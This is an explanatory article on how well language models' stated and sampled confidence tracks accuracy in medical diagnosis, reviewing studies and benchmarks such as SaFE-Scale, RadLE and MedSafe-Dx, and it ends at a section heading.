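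One proposal is to tell the model to answer only above a confidence threshold t, and to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 40% sure would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points on average by guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know, which scores 0. At exactly 90% confidence, guessing and abstaining are worth the same.

The arithmetic is certain, but it is less certain that it explains how real models behave, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence, because a test that ignores the confidence figure gives the same point for "muscle strain, 40%" as for "muscle strain, 95%".

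A test that marks one diagnosis per patient gives no credit for mentioning an embolism as a second possibility, which helps explain why the model's answer leaves out the clot. Even the proposed penalty for wrong answers doesn't fix this. If the traveller has a 95% chance of a muscle strain, answering "muscle strain" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which is still better than abstaining. If the other 5% is all embolism and the penalty for missing it is 49 points, the weight used in the chest-pain example, the expected score falls to −1.5, which is worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the use and the user.

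### Models answer as if nothing were missing

A doctor who doesn't have enough information can ask for more. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models recognise when they need more information, using 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all of which newer models have superseded.

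In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions. In the strongest, they told the models that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and asked them to be cautious if uncertain. This warning lowered average stated confidence by only one to four points, which the researchers regard as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But they had not removed any clinical facts, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its stated confidence would have widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

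The other experiment was harder to pass. The researchers replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so any other choice was wrong. The table leaves out Llama 3 because its published rates don't add up.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence, before → after removal | Wrong with over 80% confidence, before → after removal |
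|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% | 81% → 69% | 3% → 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 91% → 86% | 18% → 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 90% → 87% | 25% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 99% → nearly 100% | 50% → 76% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than the two older OpenAI models but lowered its confidence more in response to the change, so it made fewer high-confidence errors. Its confidence still didn't fall nearly enough, since it chose a wrong option on 81% of the questions.

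The experiment gave models all the facts about the patient but left the correct diagnosis out of the answer options, although the paper's subtitle refers to missing clinical information. This is closer to giving a doctor a list of diagnoses that omits pulmonary embolism than to forgetting to mention the flight. A model that worked out the diagnosis had no accurate choice, because the information was sufficient and "none of the above" wasn't available. This may account for some of the low abstention rates.

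*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that left out what they were referring to, so a model had to ask or make an assumption. An automated text search found that only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated the assumption or pointed out the gap before answering. More than half of the 471 answers were wrong, and the wrong ones contained hedging about as often as wrong answers to complete questions did.

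Instructions can make models ask clarifying questions more often. Arslan et al. tested two small OpenAI models on 200 vignettes from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. GPT-4.1 mini asked suitable clarifying questions in 7.8% of its responses, and GPT-4o mini asked none. With a framework called BODHI, which makes a model assess its uncertainty and then follow rules for responding to it, the rates rose to 97.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and 73.5% for GPT-4o mini. However, asking a question is not the same as stating lower confidence.

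In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange of the BODHI team recalls a related problem, in which models gave fluent recommendations for patients whose context was missing from their training data, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. He gives no figures. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper that Lange co-wrote, describes an invented system that instead warns a doctor about a 78-year-old's X-ray because it was trained mostly on data from younger patients.

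The observation is worth testing, but it doesn't hold for every model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that for some newer image classifiers, calibration worsened so slowly on unfamiliar pictures that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more. Their confidence must have fallen roughly as much as their accuracy, which Lange says didn't happen with the language models.

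### Some models barely use the X-ray

A vision-language model can also fail to use information in the image it is given. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two systems received only the question. One of these, the text version of MedGemma, got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the five vision-language models. Gemma 4 26B, the best of the five, got 68.8%.

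MedGemma's text version did this largely by answering yes. It gave that answer to 93% of the questions about whether a finding was present. On one set of X-rays in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma 4, but always answering yes would have scored 100%. For questions that required the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present findings a model detects and the share of absent findings it recognises as absent. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on this measure. Gemma 4 scored 63.4% and MedGemma's text version scored 53.0%.

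The researchers also kept each question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. LLaVA-Med 7B answered yes whatever the image showed. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL 32B and a newer, image-reading version of MedGemma did use the image, but when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they repeated their original answer, now wrong, in about half the cases they had first got right.

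When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, those three models either declined to answer or said no to every question about a finding. Gemma 4 declined many of them, often pointing out that there was no chest in the picture. Saying no without seeing an X-ray is dangerous if the question is about a collapsed lung, because the model could miss a life-threatening condition. LLaVA-Med's constant "yes" would instead send healthy people for unnecessary tests.

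This is the firmest evidence for any of these causes, because the researchers changed only the image and checked whether the answer changed. But it covers only short questions and no leading commercial model. It also doesn't show that ignoring an image raises confidence. Lotfinia and colleagues found only that the models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked than when it didn't. A doctor therefore can't use the confidence figure to tell whether the model used the right part of the image.

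### Rare diseases and unusual symptoms

A model's training data may contain very few examples of a rare disease, or of a common disease with unusual symptoms. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect errors about rarely mentioned facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, so a model that always outputs "I don't know" can avoid these errors, but it is not calibrated in the paper's sense.

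The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from other facts. An unusual embolism, by contrast, shares causes and symptoms with ordinary ones, so the bound doesn't give an error rate for diagnosis. The bound also doesn't predict confident errors, which must have some other cause. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give every date a low probability, including the one it guessed.

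Models may learn the textbook version of a disease best and be overconfident when a patient doesn't fit it. This is plausible but still conjecture. The confident errors in Nazzal's dementia cases with some signs of depression fit the idea, but those vignettes varied the evidence, not how rare the presentation was. A better test would give a model typical and unusual cases of the same disease, check whether its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, and compare the results with how often each presentation appears in the training data. Outsiders can't make that comparison for most commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data.

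### What makes a model sure, and what makes it omit the clot

Classifier training and preference training best explain models' high confidence. Classifier training can raise a model's confidence in "benign" from 98% to 99.9% without changing its top answer, so lowering that figure again wouldn't rank a clot above "benign". Preference training can both raise confidence and make the model more likely to miss a condition, because a model that repeats its top diagnosis more consistently also mentions the others less.

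When a model leaves out a dangerous condition, the omission has more to do with how tests award points, how the model handles missing information and whether it uses the image than with high confidence. These factors can lead to an omission even when the model is less confident. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69% when the right answer was missing, but it still usually picked a wrong one. Thin training data could also lead a model to leave out a condition, though this is a conjecture.

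A model can also name the dangerous condition and still be overconfident. A chatbot that learns to mention pulmonary embolism for every sharp chest pain may be far too sure that the pain is a muscle strain.

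## Does a model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

An overconfident model can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of its diagnoses right, and states 99% confidence for the right ones and 95% for the wrong ones. Its stated confidence is much too high overall, but a clinic that sent every answer below 97% to a doctor would catch every mistake. If the chatbot stated 99% for every diagnosis, the clinic could not use its confidence to pick out the wrong ones.

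A common measure of this separation is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Many studies simply compare average confidence on right and wrong answers, which is easier to understand but doesn't show how much the two groups overlap.

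### A gap of a few points on exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions in five specialties. The set consisted of 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams, each in its original wording and in two rephrasings by GPT-4. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current models. The table shows six of the models.

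| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Average confidence across the 12 models was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. Omar and colleagues report differences of 0.6 to 5.4 points, but their figures for Llama 3 70B are 5.9 points apart. Four models had slightly higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

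GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps between its confidence in right and wrong answers, but its scores varied by about 15 points around each average, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the scores followed a bell curve, a right answer would have had a higher score than a wrong one in only about 60% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to calibrated on average, with 70% confidence and 74% accuracy, but its confidence was only three points lower when it was wrong. It has a milder form of the problem with the hypothetical Model A, which gave every chest-pain patient the same figure.

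Less accurate models also tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its confidence on right answers. A patient who asked several chatbots the same question and trusted the most confident one would have tended to pick a less accurate model.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Each model answered 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. A second prompt showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 91%, and expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o.

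A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error (ECE), though ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average confidence was therefore at most 94.6%. Gemini 2.5 was right 90.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, and Boie and colleagues describe it as overconfident. If all of that error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was 99.8%, so it must have been almost as confident, on average, in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

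Calibration also varied by specialty, from an average ECE of 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of each figure is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions, but noise of that size doesn't explain a threefold difference between specialties.

Both studies count every wrong answer equally, whether the model named the wrong vitamin deficiency or missed a blood clot in the lung. Their results therefore don't show how confident the models were when they made the most dangerous errors.

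### Which kind of confidence separates best?

In 2024 researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, all long superseded, on medical questions without answer options. They compared the confidence each model stated, the probability it assigned to its tokens, and how well its answers agreed when it was sampled repeatedly. The questions came from US licensing exams, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a new set based on hospital cases. Physicians marked the answers.

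To measure sampling agreement, the researchers had each model answer every question 15 times. In one method, GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one. In the other, software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how close together the lists were.

Sampling agreement generally separated right from wrong answers best. On diagnosis questions, the better of its two versions reached an AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For Llama 3 it reached 0.68, and stated confidence did better. Stated confidence and token probability often fell below 0.7, the minimum the researchers had set for acceptable separation. Even at 0.79, when a right diagnosis is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one looks at least as certain about a fifth of the time.

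Measuring agreement by comparing the answers' meanings best separated right answers from wrong ones, but nearly all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, so they could not serve as probabilities. Counting matching answers separated them slightly less well but gave figures closer to the actual chance of being right. A clinic with plenty of solved cases could recalibrate the meaning-based scores, but one without them would do better with the count.

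Of the other two kinds, token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in the older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but worse in the newer ones, GPT-4 and Llama 3. This change would fit the evidence that preference training distorts token probabilities, but the models differed in too many other ways to show that preference training was the cause.

Token probability can also mislead when a model writes its answer freely, because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same diagnosis, such as "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung". A low probability may therefore reflect doubt about the phrase rather than the disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The *pre-test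 probability* is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test, which a doctor would compare with the action threshold.

Measuring confidence by sampling agreement avoids the wording problem if equivalent answers are grouped, but the resulting estimate can still be much too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method because earlier work had found it the best available measure in medicine. OpenAI's o1, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all overconfident despite low accuracy on the test. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were less accurate and even more overconfident. These models kept returning the same wrong answers.

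### Confidence in answers that could cause harm

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, graded wrong answers by the harm they could do. Their framework, SaFE-Scale, measures how safety changes with the model and the information it receives. They applied it to RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions that describe any imaging findings in words. Before any model ran, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options. An option was "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The stricter label "unsafe" was for options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

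The researchers ran 34 open-weight models on their own computers in March and April 2026. The models ranged in size from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with about half a billion parameters, to DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, with hundreds of billions. They also included versions of Llama, Gemma, MedGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers did not test any model available only through a company's servers.

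Confidence came from repeated sampling, usually 20 runs per question. Wind and colleagues did not use the share of matching answers directly. They calculated how scattered the answers were:

confidence = 1 − H / log(K + 1), where H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of runs that gave answer a, and K is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for runs with no usable answer. H is the *entropy*, which is zero when every run gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out.

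*Dangerous overconfidence* means choosing a wrong answer that is high-risk or unsafe with a confidence of at least 0.80. This threshold is stricter than 80% agreement. When a model answers a four-option question 20 times, 20 identical answers score 1, a 19–1 split scores 0.88, an 18–2 split scores just under 0.80, and a 16–4 split, which is 80% agreement, scores 0.69. The model therefore has to choose the same risky option at least 19 times to count as dangerously overconfident. Wind and colleagues stress that the score measures how stable an answer is and is not a calibrated probability of being right.

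When the models had only the question, their average accuracy was 73.5%. They made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions and were dangerously overconfident on 8.0%. Since 62 of the 200 questions had no high-risk option, the high-risk error rate was about 17% on the questions where such an error was possible.

Average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues consider this gap too small for a confidence filter and suggest that one would need about 30 points. That threshold is a judgement, because even a small gap can separate two groups if the scores within each vary little. The error rates are more informative than the gap. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors were stable enough to count as dangerous overconfidence (8.0 against 12.0), so a clinic that referred every answer below 0.80 would have caught only about a third of the high-risk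 errors. These shares are approximate because one rate uses a single answer per question and the other a majority vote.

The overall gap between right and wrong answers was 8 points here, compared with less than 2 for stated confidence in the study by Omar and colleagues. This fits the 2024 finding that sampling agreement separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. But the scales, models and questions differ, so the sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable.

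A high-risk error can be a false alarm as well as a miss. If a model mistakes a harmless growth for cancer, the patient might have an unnecessary operation, so a radiologist could reasonably label that option high-risk too. A second radiologist, using the same written rules, agreed with the high-risk labels on only 60% of the options. The rates could therefore be quite different with another expert's labels, although the same labels were used for every model and condition.

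### What extra information did to confident errors

Wind and colleagues then gave the models text to read before each question. They tried five versions and kept everything else the same.

| Text supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Short correct explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
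| Retrieved text, one search step | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The short explanations had by far the largest effect. A radiologist who already knew the correct answer wrote them, typically in about 30 words. Their effect is an upper limit on what good information could achieve, since no clinic has such a note for an undiagnosed patient. The main benefit was that the models made fewer high-risk errors. Confidence in the remaining ones was still 85.4%, compared with 98.5% on correct answers, though the gap had widened from 7 points to 13.

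A single distracting sentence reduced accuracy by less than two points. Dangerous overconfidence rose from about three questions in 200 to between four and five in 200. These numbers are small, but the models' confidence in their high-risk errors also rose, to 88.3%, even though the conflicting information should have made them less sure.

In the retrieval tests, models were given text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. A single search step reduced both high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence. The multi-step version broke each question into parts, searched for each one and wrote a report on what it found. It was more accurate than the single step, but dangerous overconfidence returned to 8.0%, the same as with no text. Compared with having no text, 14 of the 34 models showed less dangerous overconfidence with the multi-step version and 18 showed more.

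A likely reason is that all the runs use the same report. If it supports the wrong option, it can lead 20 runs to the same mistake, and sampling agreement then reflects how strongly the report is worded. A clinician who sees a detailed report and a stable answer would have two reasons to trust a mistake, though both come from the same text. Average confidence under the multi-step search was 93.0% on high-risk errors and 96.8% on correct answers, a gap of less than four percentage points.

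Asking several models doesn't solve this either. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and found that, with no text supplied, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few cases. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option. On one question, all 34 were wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. A patient who checks one chatbot's answer with another may get the same dangerous mistake from both.

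### A brain scan and a confidence threshold

The questions in RadSaFE-200 describe what a scan shows, so the models don't have to find the abnormality. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave models the images and tested whether the models' stated confidence could be used to decide which answers to accept and which to refer to a clinician.

The test used 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans, 1,206 from patients treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Eight open-weight models answered whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and stated their confidence: InternVL2.5 8B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B, Gemma 4 12B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.6 27B. The last two write out their reasoning before they answer.

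The researchers set a limit on the share of accepted answers that could be wrong. They tried every confidence threshold and kept the one that accepted the most slices within that limit. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results gave the models a better chance than they would have in practice. On the patients' slices, no threshold met a 5% limit for any model. At a 10% limit, the best threshold accepted 24.4% of the slices for Gemma 4 12B and at most 2.5% for the others.

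Gemma 4 12B's confidence was of little use because it depended on which answer the model gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. When the model reported a tumour, its stated confidence averaged 96.9% if it was right and 97.0% if it was wrong. When it reported no tumour, the average was 90.5% either way.

Such a score can still appear to work. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between confidence c and correctness z (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into two parts:

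Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + the covariance within each answer

Here q is the share of answers that are "tumour", and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average confidence in "tumour" and "no tumour" answers. PPV and NPV are the shares of "tumour" and "no tumour" answers that are right. For Gemma 4 12B, the part within each answer is close to zero, so the sign depends on which answer is right more often.

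In the glioma patients, about 83% of the model's "tumour" answers and about 44% of its "no tumour" answers were right. Since 52% of its answers were "tumour", the first term is 0.52 × 0.48 × 0.065 × 0.39, or about +0.006. In the healthy volunteers, every "tumour" answer was wrong and every "no tumour" answer was right, so the term is about −0.016. An evaluator would therefore conclude that higher confidence went with right answers if they tested only the patients, and with wrong answers if they tested only the volunteers, even though the model behaved the same way in both groups. Both values are approximate because they use average confidence from the two groups combined.

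The choice of test group also affects which model looks safest. InternVL2.5 8B was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' slices, so it met the 5% limit there without referring any. But it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. A hospital that validated its threshold on healthy people would have favoured a model that tends to answer "no tumour".

For missed tumours, the relevant figure is a model's confidence in its "no tumour" answers. In the patients, at least 54% of every model's "no tumour" answers were wrong. MedGemma missed more than half of the abnormal slices, yet its stated confidence averaged 95%. Larger abnormalities were easier to find, but average confidence hardly changed with their size, even where the detection rate nearly doubled. For two models, accepting every "tumour" answer, a rule that needs no confidence figure, kept more slices at a 20% error limit than any confidence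 threshold did.

These error rates would not carry over to ordinary patients. Seventy per cent of the patients' slices were abnormal, and the reference standard counted changes caused by surgery or radiotherapy as well as tumour. A radiologist would also look at the whole scan instead of a single slice. A wrong "no tumour" on one slice is therefore not equivalent to missing a patient's tumour, though the study is still closer to the problem of dangerous conditions than an exam is.

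Other confidence measures may do better on images. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues that compared nine measures on medical image questions. The measures included self-reports, scores calculated from a model's internal values, and separately trained predictors of error. The nine measures differed most when confidence was high, which is when a clinician would be most likely to act without checking.

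### Radiologists against the current models

RadLE 2.0, a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, includes the leading commercial models of 2026, which the studies so far leave out. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results, ahead of a full scientific paper the lab has announced.

Sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases from images. They rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A highly confident answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

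Two very different models could get the same total score. The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 138 right and 62 wrong would score 760. A model that got 76 right with full confidence and answered "I don't know" to the other 124 would also score 760, but without making any confident wrong diagnoses. The total is useful for ranking models, but a hospital would also need to know the number of high-confidence errors.

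Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to the radiologists', but did not lead the confidence-weighted ranking. It must have lost more points to confident errors than Claude Fable 5 did, or earned fewer for right answers because it was less confident in them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a radiologist. The open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

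The cases are probably harder than a typical day's work. Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) presented the first version of the test in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In a later post from the lab, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) describe the cases as complex and the selection as deliberately skewed. They report scores of 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Hard cases are good for finding confident errors, but they are a poor way to estimate how common those errors are. The scoring also treats every wrong diagnosis alike, so a missed haemorrhage counts no more than a misnamed benign cyst.

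Patients may use a chatbot to explain a radiologist's written report. Researchers tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this task. The models were 98% accurate on facts but only 82% accurate when interpreting the findings. They also rated their own confidence out of ten. Among the errors that the researchers considered critical to safety, the share rated 8 or higher was 94% for GPT-4o mini, 100% for Grok and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures cover only errors, so on their own they can't show whether the models were more confident when they were right.

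### Do newer models do better?

Newer models get more answers right, so they make fewer confident errors in total, but there is much less evidence that their remaining errors are easier to spot. Across the models and conditions in SaFE-Scale, confidence on wrong answers was 0.4 points higher for each extra point of accuracy. One explanation is that better models stop making low-confidence errors, which leaves the questions on which they consistently favour the wrong answer. However, the models also differed in size, design and training, so accuracy may not explain the difference in confidence.

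Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in GPT-4 and Llama 3 than in the models they replaced. Boie and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same questions and found an ECE of 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.063 for GPT-5. But calibration can improve without any change in how confident a model is. If a model always states 98% confidence and its accuracy rises from 86% to 91%, its ECE falls from 0.12 to 0.07. It makes 90 mistakes in 1,000 answers instead of 140, but it still states 98% confidence in all 90.

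## How often do models fail to flag a dangerous condition?

Three recent tests come closer to measuring dangerous omissions than exam questions do, but their headline failure rates range from about 2% to more than 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a failure.

### How MedSafe-Dx works

Cortico's MedSafe-Dx tests whether a model can tell which patients a general practitioner should send for urgent tests or referral. Its patients come from *DDXPlus* (2022), a public dataset in which Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues simulated about 1.3 million people. Each has one of 49 conditions, most of which can cause a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. According to *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the records, the simulation combined a medical knowledge base with a rule-based diagnosis program and draws on 110 possible symptoms and 113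 items of medical history. DDXPlus also rates each condition's severity from 1 (most severe) to 5.

Version 0.3 of MedSafe-Dx came out on 1 October 2026 and uses 900 of these patients. The model receives an intake summary of each patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, with a note that anything not listed is absent. It gets no pulse, temperature, examination or test results, and it can't ask questions. It answers with up to five diagnoses, each with a probability of at least 2%, an optional flag, and one sentence on whether the patient needs escalation.

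The test scores only the flag, so it measures misses regardless of the model's confidence. If two models leave the flag empty, they score the same even if one gives a harmless diagnosis a 95% probability and the other gives it 40%.

Cortico classes 640 of the patients as serious. Of these, 500 have a condition in the most dangerous of its three tiers, such as pulmonary embolism. The other 140 have a condition in a lower tier but would still need action under a guideline, for example because they have black stools. Cortico classes the remaining 260 patients as benign.

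The penalty is 7 points when a model misses a case by flagging nothing serious in a patient with a serious condition, and 1 point when it flags the wrong danger or raises a false alarm in a patient with a benign condition. This 7-to-1 ratio corresponds to an action threshold of 12.5%. Cortico based the ratio on research into tolerable rates of under-triage (about 5%) and over-triage (about 35%). It calls the ratio provisional and doesn't claim that it measures harm.

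The final score compares the model with a crude policy that flags a possible heart attack in every patient:

score = 100 × (1 − model's average cost / crude policy's average cost)

The crude policy flags every serious patient, but it flags the wrong condition in 74.4% of them and raises a false alarm for every benign patient. Cortico weights the two groups equally, so the policy's average penalty is (0.744 + 1) / 2 = 0.872. Claude Opus 5.5 has an average penalty of about 0.231, which gives it a score of 73.5. A perfect model scores 100, and one that never flags anything scores −301.

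### Few misses, many false alarms

The table shows ten of the 20 models.

| Model | Serious patients missed | Benign patients flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 73.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% | 69.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 30.4% | 57.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 10.2% | 23.5% | 40.5 |
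| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 19.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 23.1% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | −116.6 |

The other ten models missed between 2.2% and 7.7% of serious patients. They are Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b. Fable 5.1 came second with a score of 71.1, but the top five scores are too close for the test to rank those models reliably.

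Llama 3.1 8B raised the fewest false alarms because it flagged few patients. GPT-5.2, an older model that Cortico included as a reference, missed no more patients than the newest models but flagged far more patients with benign conditions. On this test, the top models have recently improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms.

Even the best model's false alarms would matter in a practice where few patients are seriously ill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition and Opus 5.5 performs as it did here. It would miss fewer than one of the 20 but flag about 271 of the other 980. If one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, following its flags would do as much harm as about 290 false alarms, compared with 980 for flagging nobody. At Cortico's ratio of 7 to 1, flagging nobody would do less harm, equivalent to 140 false alarms compared with about 275. These figures are only illustrative,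 because Cortico drew patients condition by condition and real practices see a different mix.

### Which patients the models missed

No model outside the Llama family missed any of the 25 patients with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), or any case of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), heart attack or angina. But with only 25 embolism patients, a model that misses one clot in ten would still catch them all about 7% of the time. A model also counts as catching a clot if it flags any serious condition, so one that named a heart attack instead would be penalized for naming the wrong dangerous condition but not for a miss. The patient would still go for urgent tests, though perhaps not the right ones at first.

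GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers, which account for most of their 13 and 14 total misses. GPT-5.2 missed five and Opus 5.5 missed none. The summaries may partly explain these misses, because an error in converting the DDXPlus codes to text turns jaundice, a typical sign of this cancer, into a "yellow skin lesion". Cortico removed patients who had no other sign of the cancer, but others with the same wording may remain. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5.5 read the same summaries. The published counts don't show whether a model listed the cancer without flagging it or never listed it.

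Two models with nearly the same overall miss rate can differ considerably in how often they miss the most dangerous conditions. Opus 5.5 missed none of the 500 patients whose actual condition was in Cortico's most dangerous tier, while GPT-6.1 Sol missed 13 and GPT-6 Astra missed 12. All 12 of Opus 5.5's misses were in patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) or cluster headache, which are in lower tiers. Those cases were serious because of a warning sign, such as weakness in the face or a limb along with a headache, which may mean a stroke.

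The false alarms are concentrated too. Every model outside the Llama family flagged at least 15 of the 18 patients with benign localised swelling, and 12 models flagged at least 17 of the 18 with bronchitis. Some of this caution is probably reasonable, since a doctor would normally examine the patient before deciding that a swelling or a cough was harmless.

### Does a doctor's harmless diagnosis mislead the model?

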